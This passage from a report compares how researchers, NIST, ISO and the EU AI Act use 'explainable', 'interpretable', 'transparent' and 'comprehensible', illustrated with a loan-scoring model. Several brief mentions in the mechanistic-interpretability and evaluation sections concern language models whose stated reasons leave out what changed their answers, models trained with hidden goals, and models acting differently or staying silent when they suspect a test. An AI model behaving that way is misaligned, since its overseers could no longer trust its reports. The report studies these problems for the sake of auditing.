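Other researchers use "comprehensible" to classify systems, without testing whether anyone learns from them. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, distinguish three existing types of system and propose a fourth, which they call truly explainable.

| Type | What the user gets | Loan version |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | An output with no insight into how it came about | A web form that returns "refused" |
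| Interpretable | A mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs that the user can study and understand | The formula, in the hands of the risk manager |
| Comprehensible | Symbols, such as words or images, that help the user relate the input to the output | "Refused: income, debts, missed payment" |
| Truly explainable | A complete line of reasoning that the system itself has worked out | A refusal with an argument that connects these facts to the risk of default |

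A comprehensible system can be opaque inside. Doran and colleagues compare it to a doctor who tells a patient what the test results indicate without describing how the tests work. The same doctor can take other doctors through the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis, which corresponds to an interpretable model. The loan model could also be both comprehensible and interpretable if the lender gave its staff the formula and its applicants a list of factors.

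In this scheme, comprehensibility is a matter of degree, because users must work out for themselves what the symbols mean. Doran and colleagues consider this dangerous, since people with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. An applicant who reads "income, debts, missed payment" might wrongly conclude that fixing any one of them would be enough. A truly explainable system would combine the symbols with a database of knowledge about the subject and do the reasoning for the user.

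The main weakness of this definition is that it does not require the symbols to be accurate. It seems to cover the lender's misleading letter, which gave the missed payment as the only reason for the refusal. It also seems to cover a language model that gives fluent reasons for its answers, even though experiments with planted hints have found that such reasons often leave out what changed the answer.

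Doran and colleagues present their category as an echo of Michie's strong and ultra-strong learning, but they do not require any improvement in human performance. Muggleton and colleagues, by contrast, want comprehensibility to be a direct property of the result, without a separate interpretation step. Tarek Besold co-authored both papers, which appeared about a year apart, so the word can have two meanings even within one researcher's publications.

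### Comprehensible AI as a parent term

Bruckert and colleagues developed a framework for medical diagnosis that divides comprehensible AI mainly by the question being asked. IML concerns *how* a model works as a whole, which people ideally understand before the model makes any decisions. XAI explains afterwards *why* the model produced a particular result. This division fits how they link transparency to experts and comprehensibility to the people a decision affects.

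Bruckert and colleagues also distinguish making something *explicable*, which means laying out the facts, from making it *explainable*, which includes giving the reasons in a form that people can understand. Sending the applicant both formulas would only lay out the facts.

The framework also includes interactive machine learning, in which people correct a model or add their own knowledge to it. The goal is a dialogue that improves the joint performance of people and machines. For instance, a loan officer who knew that a missed payment was the bank's mistake could tell the system to ignore it.

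Schwalbe and Finzel adopt this framework and make interactivity a condition of comprehensibility. People must be able to explore the model and its reasons step by step, or to change the system. A printed copy of the loan formula would not meet this condition, but a web page where applicants could try different incomes and debts might. Schwalbe and Finzel also call ultra-strong machine learning the ultimate goal of comprehensible AI, which connects the framework to the older meaning. However, someone could build such a web page without checking whether anyone learned from it.

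Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024) propose a slightly different division in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, a survey of learning methods for networks of linked facts, such as "Klara works at BMW". They noticed that researchers used "explainable" both for a complete model that people could read and for a method that could only analyse a separate model. They therefore assign readable models to interpretable machine learning (IML) and methods that explain a black box from outside to explainable AI (XAI), with comprehensible AI as the parent of both. They point out that an IML model's explanation is faithful to how it decides, whereas an XAI method's explanation may not be.

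The two frameworks agree on the most familiar cases but not on all of them:

| What someone does | Bruckert and colleagues | Schramm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole loan formula | IML | IML |
| Uses the formula to explain one refusal | XAI, since it concerns one result | IML, since the model is readable |
| Uses LIME to explain one decision by a neural network | XAI | XAI |
| Summarises a finished neural network's overall behaviour | Unclear, since the account is global but comes afterwards | XAI |

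The disagreement arises because Bruckert and colleagues pair global accounts with readable models and local accounts with explanations after the fact. These pairings are common but not necessary. The version by Schramm and colleagues is easier to apply, because it is usually obvious whether an explanation comes from the model itself or from a separate method. It also helps a lender judge how far to trust the explanation.

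Schramm and colleagues exclude methods that justify a decision by reasoning unrelated to how the model reached it. A persuasive letter to the applicant, written without consulting the model, would therefore not count as comprehensible AI, though it might satisfy the definition by Doran and colleagues. Schramm and colleagues are not entirely consistent, however, because they write that comprehensible AI makes a black box transparent but also that XAI methods leave its internal processing hidden.

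### Transparency without comprehension

Sokol and Vogt (2023) dispute the assumption that a readable model is comprehensible, which a lender might draw from both frameworks. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, where "ante-hoc" means by design, they argue that transparency is necessary for comprehensibility but not sufficient. By transparency they mean that people can inspect and understand the parts of the model and its data, which is narrower than being able to justify how somebody built it.

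They mention the familiar problem of decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, growing too large to take in. They also give two less obvious examples:

- A linear model can use only a few inputs and still be incomprehensible if those inputs are abstract numbers from another system. If the lender replaced income, debts and missed payments with three outputs of a neural network, the loan formula would look just as simple, but nobody would know what its weights meant.
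- Even a small model can mislead. In a study that Sokol and Vogt cite, people who looked at a decision tree tended to pick the question at the top as the most important, which is not always right.

For this reason, they describe explainability as the result of reasoning about a transparent model in a particular context. A person can do the reasoning, or an algorithm can do part of it. For example, a program could search a large decision tree for the nearest branch that leads to approval and show the applicant only how that branch differs from their own. The explanation would be faithful and short even if the whole tree were unreadable. The required-income rule is a similar case, since a little algebra turned a transparent formula into something a trainee could use.

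Sokol and Vogt rely on argument and examples, but the Island Game supports their argument. The three-move rule was open to inspection, yet the people who saw explanations based on it got worse.

Their claim that transparency is necessary is harder to defend in general. An applicant can understand and use the statement "an income of 82.5 would have led to approval" even if the model is a black box. Sokol and Vogt accept that such a counterfactual is truthful but consider it a partial view that does not extend to other cases. Transparency therefore seems necessary for understanding how a model works, but not for understanding every useful fact about one of its decisions. Doran and colleagues, who allow a comprehensible system to be opaque, probably mean the second kind of understanding.

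### Does the parent term help?

A parent term lets a hospital or lender say that it wants comprehensible AI before choosing between a readable model and an explained black box. It also allows IML and XAI to have separate meanings, which is difficult when XAI refers to both the whole field and one part of it.

But the term can remove confusion only if people know about it, and "comprehensible" already had a meaning. Someone familiar with Michie's criteria might expect comprehensible AI to have passed a test on people, while a reader of Bruckert and colleagues would expect a combination of IML and XAI. The framework also has more than one version, so an author who only names it leaves the version unclear.

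Use of the term "comprehensible AI" appears to be limited. Schramm and colleagues report that related surveys usually refer to XAI instead, and that researchers sometimes use all three terms interchangeably. The papers by Bruckert, Schwalbe and Schramm, each with co-authors, all involve the same research group at the University of Bamberg. The framework may still be sound, but a lender that asked a supplier for "comprehensible AI" would probably have to explain what it meant.

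The parent term also leaves out much of what the auditor wants. Neither IML nor XAI, as these frameworks define them, includes an account of where a model's parameters came from. Sokol and Vogt discuss provenance, but they mean the source of an explanation, such as the model itself or a separate approximation. Bruckert and colleagues come closest, because they want comprehensible systems to account for biased samples, wrong labels and missing measurements. However, they list these among many desirable properties and do not require a record of the training data or of the choices people made. A lender could meet the main conditions of either framework without comparing its records with the bank statements that would reveal the 60 errors.

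## Task-oriented and process-oriented framings and how each is tested

The trainee would be content with any account that leads to better decisions on loan files. This is the standard of a *task-oriented framing*, in which designers start from what a particular person needs to ask, decide or do. The auditor needs a true account of where the weights came from, even if nobody finds it easy to use. That is the standard of a *process-oriented framing*, in which designers start from how a result or a model came about.

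The same explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. If the lender replaced the loan formula with a neural network that made the same decisions, the required-income rule would help the trainee as much as before, but it would no longer describe how the computer decides. A printout of every weight in the network would describe the network accurately but would not help the trainee.

The terms "task-oriented" and "process-oriented" are a way of describing the literature, not a settled standard, and no author appears to have applied them to the four labels. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (2021) draws what is probably the nearest published distinction, between behaviour-based and process-based transparency. Process-based transparency covers the whole process from development to use, including the source of the data, the purpose of the model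 and the team responsible for it. Explaining a model may require either kind of transparency or both. However, both kinds describe the system, so the distinction leaves out what the recipient wants to do.

### Three meanings of "process"

"Process" can refer to at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Process | Loan version | How to check an account of it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation: the steps from an input to an output | The formula turns the applicant's file into a score of −1.7 | Recalculate the score, or change an input and see what happens |
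| Training: the steps that set the parameters | Data on past borrowers produced the weight of −0.8 | Inspect the records and retrain the model |
| Governance: the decisions and controls around the system | The lender set the cut-off at 0.5, and nobody compared the recorded defaults with bank statements | Read policies and minutes, and interview staff |

An explanation can describe one process correctly while omitting a fault in another. The statement "The missed payment subtracted 0.8 from your score" correctly describes the computation, but it does not reveal that 60 of the defaults used to set the weight were clerical errors, or that the lender had no procedure for catching them. Someone who asks a lender to explain "the process" should therefore specify which one, because a correct answer about the wrong process is easy to mistake for full disclosure.

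### The ICO's split between process and outcome

A better-known distinction comes from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* advises organisations on explaining AI-assisted decisions to the people they affect. (The guidance is under review because of a 2025 change in the law.) One part of it, ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, describes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. It divides each type in two:

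- *Process-based* explanations show that the organisation followed good governance practices when it designed and used the system.
- *Outcome-based* explanations clarify the result of a particular decision in plain language.

The ICO's distinction between process-based and outcome-based explanations differs from the one between process-oriented and task-oriented framings. The ICO uses "process" to mean governance and the handling of training data. Its outcome-based rationale includes how a model's variables and rules turn inputs into outputs. In the guidance, both kinds of explanation have the same main purpose, to justify a result to the person it affects, so a process-based explanation can serve a task.

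| | Outcome-based (ICO) | Process-based (ICO) |
|---|---|---|
| Task-oriented | "An income of 82.5 would have led to approval" | A short account of how the lender checks its records, written to help applicants decide whether to challenge a refusal |
| Process-oriented | The full calculation of the applicant's score | A log of who entered each default and who checked it |

All four combinations are possible, so a lender that has given "process-based explanations" in the ICO's sense may not have described how its model computes its outputs.

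### Where the four labels fall

Explainable AI is mostly task-oriented, because it starts from somebody's question. Interpretable and transparent machine learning are both process-oriented, but interpretable machine learning concerns the computation, while transparent machine learning concerns training and the choices behind it. Comprehensible machine learning draws on both framings. Michie's ultra-strong criterion measures how well people perform after studying the machine's own rules. The newer framework covers both how a model works and why it produced a result.

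These are only tendencies. LIME belongs to explainable AI, yet its objective penalises explanations that depart from the model's behaviour. Rudin defends readable models partly because they help with a task, since a judge can combine a readable score with facts missing from the database.

Mechanistic interpretability has the most exceptions, because some researchers now study a network's internals mainly to find or fix particular faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this "pragmatic interpretability" as one of six orientations in the field. Researchers who take this approach choose *proxy tasks*, which they can measure on today's models as a stand-in for making more powerful future models safe. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams who hadn't been told the goal to find it. In another project, researchers changed how a model behaved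 when it recognised a test, without fully explaining the mechanism.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) built a small example of this kind in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They trained one network on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. A language model, standing in for a human judge, then had to tell which data a network had been trained on, with or without a list of the internal features that mattered most to its output. Lists of one or two features did not improve the judge's accuracy, but a list of five raised it by four percentage points. The top three features already contained nearly all the useful information, so the judge was not making full use of it. Because the judge was a language model, the experiment is weak evidence about human auditors.

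In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose extending this approach to the whole field by judging interpretability research on whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside the field, though they do not want to discourage exploratory work. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to a purely pragmatic standard. It argues that success on a proxy task shows little about the real goal unless the evidence also rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail later. For example, an analyst might correct a lender's network by suppressing a feature labelled "missed payments". If the feature actually tracked something that only accompanied missed payments in the test files, such as an old account type, the correction could stop working for new customers.

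The objection is strongest where nobody can check the final result directly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) addresses this problem with an evaluation that checks explanations of a language model's behaviour by altering the prompt and running the model again. Anyone with access to the model could do the same, so doing well on the evaluation does not by itself make a tool useful. The hope is that good results justify more trust in the tool on questions without a known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but does not mention it. They do so only to the extent that the checkable questions resemble the uncheckable ones. A lender that can measure the outcome it cares about has less need for such indirect evidence.

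Understanding an AI's process can also help people with a task, such as deciding when to use the AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which specialists made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when they learned from the explanation that the AI's logic differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence.

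### Holistic explainable AI

Some researchers deliberately combine the framings. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* proposes *holistic explainable AI* (HXAI), which explains every stage of an analysis and adapts the explanation to the user. It has six components, which would cover questions like these for the loan model:

| Component | Loan question |
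|---|---|
| Data | Who recorded the defaults? |
| Analysis set-up | Why did the lender choose these three facts? |
| Learning process | How did training arrive at −0.8? |
| Model output | Why did the lender refuse this applicant? |
| Model quality | How often is the model wrong? |
| Communication channel | In what form should the answer reach the user? |

A bank of 112 questions lists what users may want to know. An agent built on a language model would draw on technical tools and records, then write an answer at the right level. According to the proposal, most existing work on explainable AI covers only the model's output, and engineers and decision-makers often misunderstand each other during project handovers.

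HXAI has a task-oriented starting point and largely process-oriented content. This shows that the two framings are compatible, but if a lender promised "explainable AI" in this broad sense, people would be unsure what it was offering.

The framework's three user groups are data scientists, data analysts, and domain experts or decision-makers. The refused applicant is not in any of them, although a loan officer could pass an answer on. The agent also creates a new need for checking, because it could write a clear and satisfying account of the training data that the records do not support, and the user would have no reason to doubt it. HXAI's definition requires an explanation to be accurate as well as easy to understand, so a user satisfaction survey would not be a sufficient test.

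### Fidelity tests and Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

A process-oriented test measures an explanation's faithfulness to the model, also called *fidelity*. The lender could check how often a simplified rule and the network agree on new files, or change an input and see whether the output shifts as the explanation implies. These checks require access to the model but no volunteers. A task-oriented test needs people, so the lender would give explanations to some loan officers and not to others, then compare their decisions.

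*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three levels of evaluation, which differ in how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who does what | Loan version |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users do the real task | Loan officers decide on applications, and the lender later checks who repaid |
| Human-grounded | Other people do a simplified task | Volunteers predict what the model will do with an invented file |
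| Functionally-grounded | Nobody takes part, and a formal measure stands in for quality | An analyst counts the inputs in the formula |

For application-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the method's explanations with ones written by people. A short note from an experienced colleague, for instance, might help a loan officer more than any automated method. Human-grounded tests are cheaper because anyone can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, simulate the model's output, or say what would change it. Functionally-grounded tests are cheapest, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the formal measure.

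Fidelity has no level of its own in this scheme. The scheme's examples of formal measures, such as how few features a model uses, concern ease of reading. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a later survey, instead uses "functionally-grounded" for how well an explanation reflects the model and "human-grounded" for how useful it is to people. The lender's letter that blamed only the missed payment would do very well on a count of features and badly on a test of fidelity, so "functionally-grounded evaluation" could support opposite conclusions about it, depending on the definition.

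Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that people need explanations mainly when they cannot fully specify the problem. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail or discriminate. This suggests a limit to task-oriented tests, since a lender cannot design a test for a fault nobody has thought of. An accurate account of the model might reveal such a fault.

They left open whether results at the cheaper levels predict results at the more expensive ones. Two sets of experiments have since given some reason to doubt that they do.

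### Simulating a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which adds up weighted facts much as the loan model does. The model used either two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the predictions were nearly always the same, so only the presentation differed.

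In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-fact model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing the predictions. That version was therefore the most interpretable by a common human-grounded test.

This did not improve their own estimates. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done best to follow it. People with the readable two-fact model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box.

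The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and so predicted far too high a price. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
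| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, closer to the US average | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a simple warning removed the disadvantage, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. The third experiment suggests that having people form their own view first could also be a remedy.

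The experiments used one kind of model, one subject and members of the public, and their clearest evidence comes from a few invented apartments, so they don't show that readable models hide errors in general. The researchers chose those apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing how much each bathroom raised the predicted price. The formula therefore helped its designers with one task, although it distracted participants during another. A lender might reasonably give the loan formula to its risk manager, who looks for weaknesses in advance, and hide it by default from loan officers, who have a few minutes for each file.

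### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with real decisions more directly. People looked at photographs of 24 meals and considered whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four similar meals as examples or by listing the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised.

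In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these 102 people, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation in turn.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its help |
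|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Examples (62% of people) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Average trust, out of 5 | Examples 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Examples 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

Based on the proxy task, a designer would have expected people to prefer the examples, but in the decision task they preferred the ingredients. A designer who followed that preference would have picked the ingredients, which made people worse at catching errors. The proxy task did not show this difference in accuracy.

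Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task forces people to study an explanation, while someone making a decision can skim or ignore it. They found some support for this by accident. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, as participants in the proxy task did. Talking may have made them pay more attention. But the group was small and its members were mostly graduate students, so other differences could explain the result.

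Overall accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. The last difference is less certain than it looks because the comparison group had only 19 people and the statistical test appears to treat each of their answers as a separate observation. Participants would also have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

The experiment also provides no evidence about fidelity, because the researchers wrote the explanations for an AI that did not exist, so the explanations had no actual computation to match. It shows that the results of one test with people can lead to wrong conclusions about the results of another, but it covered only two styles of explanation and one fairly low-stakes task.

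### Do explanations improve decisions?

The best recent summary of such experiments is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combines results from 27 papers. The tasks ask people to choose between set options, such as whether a review is genuine or not. The effects below are differences between group averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

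| Comparison | People | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that the average person with an AI's answers and explanations does better than about 70% of people without help. An effect of 0.09 means that person does better than about 54% of people who have only the AI's answers, so most of the benefit comes from the answers.

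Even the small effect may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because of how they assigned people to groups, and 0.05 in studies with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that weight features, give examples or describe counterfactuals.

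The average can be near zero even if explanations help in some settings and harm in others. Haag also counted only correct answers, and left out studies that asked people to predict what a model would do or that gave explanations only after the task. The result therefore does not show whether explanations are faithful, whether a trainee could learn from them, or whether they would help a refused applicant contest a decision. It is still evidence against a lender's assumption that explanations will make its loan officers noticeably more accurate.

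Research on generative AI, which produces text or images, seems more encouraging, but the evidence is tentative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, and the gain was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This compares different experiments, so the AI systems that gave explanations may also have been more capable or worked on easier tasks. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and they regard the finding as exploratory. Haag's comparison with AI alone is better evidence about what explanations add, though it is less informative about the newest systems.

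Guo and colleagues offer a way to estimate in advance whether an explanation could help. They compare the best result a decision-maker could expect with and without the facts of each case:

greatest possible gain = best expected result using the facts − best expected result without them

An ideal decision-maker who already knew how the facts relate to the outcome would gain nothing from an explanation, because explanation methods use only those facts and the model's prediction. Explanations can only help people who have not made full use of that information.

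They applied this approach to two earlier experiments. In the first, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews unaided, so they had much room to improve, and highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by ten percentage points. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The analysis suggests that explanations could add little to what people could already do in this task.

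In the hotel experiment, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by seven points. Perhaps it made people read more carefully or rely more on the AI. Random highlighting has no fidelity, so better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is true.

A task-oriented test also depends on correct records of the outcome. Suppose each repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and each default costs 2. Of the 1,560 past borrowers behind the weight on missed payments, 1,160 are recorded as repaying and 400 as defaulting, so lending to everyone would have earned 1,160 − 800 = 360 units. Refusing everyone with a missed payment would have earned 800 − 400 = 400, so an explanation that persuaded loan officers to do this would appear to gain 40 units. But 60 of the recorded defaults were repayments. With the correct figures, lending to everyone would have earned 1,220 − 680 = 540 units, and the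 explanation that passed the test would have cost the lender 140.

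## How laws and standards use the four words

A lender that has to answer a refused applicant may care more about which explanations the law requires than about which ones improve decisions. Official texts use most of the same terms as researchers, but they use them to specify who must give what information to whom. Some of these texts are voluntary guidance, while the European Union's rules bind lenders directly.

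### NIST: what, how and why

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) distinguishes three of the words by the question each can answer.

| Word | Question | Loan version |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened in the system? | The lender took the weight on missed payments from 1,560 past loans, set the cut-off at 0.5 and refused this file |
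| Explainability | How did the system reach the decision? | The formula turned three facts into a score of −1.7, which is below zero |
| Interpretability | Why did it decide this, and what does that mean for the user? | The applicant earns too little for someone with these debts and a missed payment |

Transparency is the broadest of NIST's three terms. It covers design decisions, training data, the structure of the model, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy it and when. This is close to the definition by Roscher and colleagues, but they ask whether the designer can describe and motivate the process, whereas NIST asks how much information is available to the people who interact with the system. A lender that keeps perfect records but shows them to no one could meet Roscher and colleagues' definition but not NIST's.

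NIST also recommends recording where training data came from and helping to trace decisions back to parts of the data. The first mostly requires good record-keeping, but tracing decisions is much harder for large networks, as the mixed results with influence functions suggest.

NIST has already changed its definitions once. In its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), transparency concerned whether a system's output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability whether people could easily understand how the model operates, and interpretability whether they could use its output to make a meaningful decision. The last two definitions have changed little since then, but transparency has changed from a judgement about outputs to a requirement about the system's whole history. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change again.

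### Four principles for explanations

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report also known as NISTIR 8312, propose four principles for systems that have to be explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
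- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The lender's letter that gave the missed payment as the only reason meets the first two principles but fails the third, which is another name for faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues deliberately set no standard of quality for the first principle, so even a false explanation can satisfy it. They distinguish the third from the accuracy of the decision, and they let the level of detail vary with the audience. An applicant might need only the main reasons, while an engineer might need the weights.

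The fourth principle requires more than an explanation. The loan formula returns a probability for any three numbers, with no warning that the refused applicant earns far less than the borrowers whose records were used to set the weight on missed payments. To meet the principle, the lender would have to add a check that detects such applications and either withholds an answer or passes them to a person.

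In this report, "process" includes the system's design, its documentation and information about its data, so an explainable system could also provide some of the information the auditor wants. Two years later, NIST placed most of that material under transparency.

### Explanation as mechanism, interpretation as meaning

The psychological basis for NIST's how-and-why division comes from *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021; NISTIR 8367). It draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information at several levels of precision at once. These levels include the *verbatim*, such as an exact probability, and the *gist*, a simple meaning such as "some chance of rain". People tend to base decisions on the least precise version that still makes a useful distinction.

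On this view, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation is what the output means for a person's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

Broniatowski applies this to a rental applicant whom a logistic regression marked for rejection. The explanation lists the model's coefficients, inserts the applicant's values and shows that the result falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and needs to establish one. He expects explanations to suit technical staff, who can use them to find faults, and interpretations to suit people who know the subject but not the technology.

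Broniatowski also co-authored the four principles, but the two reports use "explanation" differently. The four principles require an explanation to be understandable to its intended recipient, who may be a member of the public. In Broniatowski's other report, an explanation is typically technical and likely to confuse a member of the public. A supplier that promised "explanations" could therefore cite the four principles and deliver a short letter, or cite the other report and deliver a page of coefficients.

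A gist can be simple and meaningful but still mislead, as the lender's letter does, so interpretations need to be tested for accuracy as much as explanations do.

US credit law contains such a test without relying on the distinction. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, quoted by Broniatowski, requires a creditor to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The letter about the missed payment would probably not comply, because income and debts also lowered the score, but a letter that listed all three factors might.

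### ISO/IEC definitions

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. In a note, the standard links explainability to the question "Why?", which NIST assigns to interpretability, and adds that an explanation need not argue that the system took the best course of action. A list of the three factors would fit this definition even if the lender's policy were unwise.

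The standard defines transparency twice. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to the people concerned, and a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to them. The main difficulty is deciding what is "appropriate". For example, the lender could publish the model's design and data sources without mentioning that nobody had compared the recorded defaults with bank statements.

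ISO/IEC TS 6254 is a technical specification on the explainability and interpretability of machine-learning models and AI systems. It describes methods for meeting the objectives of different groups, such as policymakers and end users, at each stage of a system's life. It offers guidance on choosing a method, so a lender could not satisfy an applicant who was refused a loan just by citing the specification.

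### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules according to risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that denies people a loan among high-risk uses. The Act distinguishes a *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from a *deployer*, who uses it, though a lender that built its own model would be both.

| Provision | What someone must produce | For whom | When it applies |
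|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | A system and instructions that let deployers interpret its output | Deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Article 53 | A summary of the content used for training | The public | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Formally since 2 August 2026, but the effect is disputable |

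Article 13 requires transparency, but this concerns the use of the system more than the history of its parameters. The instructions for the loan model would have to state that 0.15 is an estimated probability of repayment, how accurate such estimates are and where they may fail. They would also have to be "comprehensible to deployers". The Article does not require a readable model, so a provider could supply a neural network with a good guide to its scores. It also does not give the refused applicant a right to see the guide.

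Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, so it would not apply to the loan formula. If the lender used a language model to assess files, the company that built the model would have to publish a summary of its training content. This summary could show broad sources of data, but not how any of them affected a particular refusal. The Article separately requires the company to provide documentation to authorities and to companies that build on the model.

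Article 86 is the closest to explainable AI. The lender would have to tell the applicant whether the score alone decided the application or a loan officer also considered it, and which facts mattered most. The deployer has this duty but may need the provider's help to fulfil it.

The Act also uses "transparency" in Article 50 for the much simpler duties of telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content. A chatbot could fully comply even if no one could explain how it works. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

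### Which duties apply now

The dates in the table reflect a recent change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. The date for high-risk AI in regulated products is August 2028.

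Companies that follow the EU's *harmonised standards* are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one for the Act, on quality management, so no harmonised standard yet specifies how much a loan officer must be able to interpret. According to the European Parliament, the Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and refers companies to a code of practice instead. The code may help them comply, but it does not create the same presumption.

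It is harder to say when Article 86 starts to apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended Article 113, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. On that reading, the applicant already has the right. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, so a lender could argue that its model is not yet legally high-risk. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

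The applicant's argument seems slightly better on the wording, but relying on it would be risky. It is also somewhat doubtful whether a formula with four parameters is an "AI system" under the Act, though the neural network that might replace it clearly would be. If the refusal was fully automated, the applicant could more safely rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which doesn't depend on either question.

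### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

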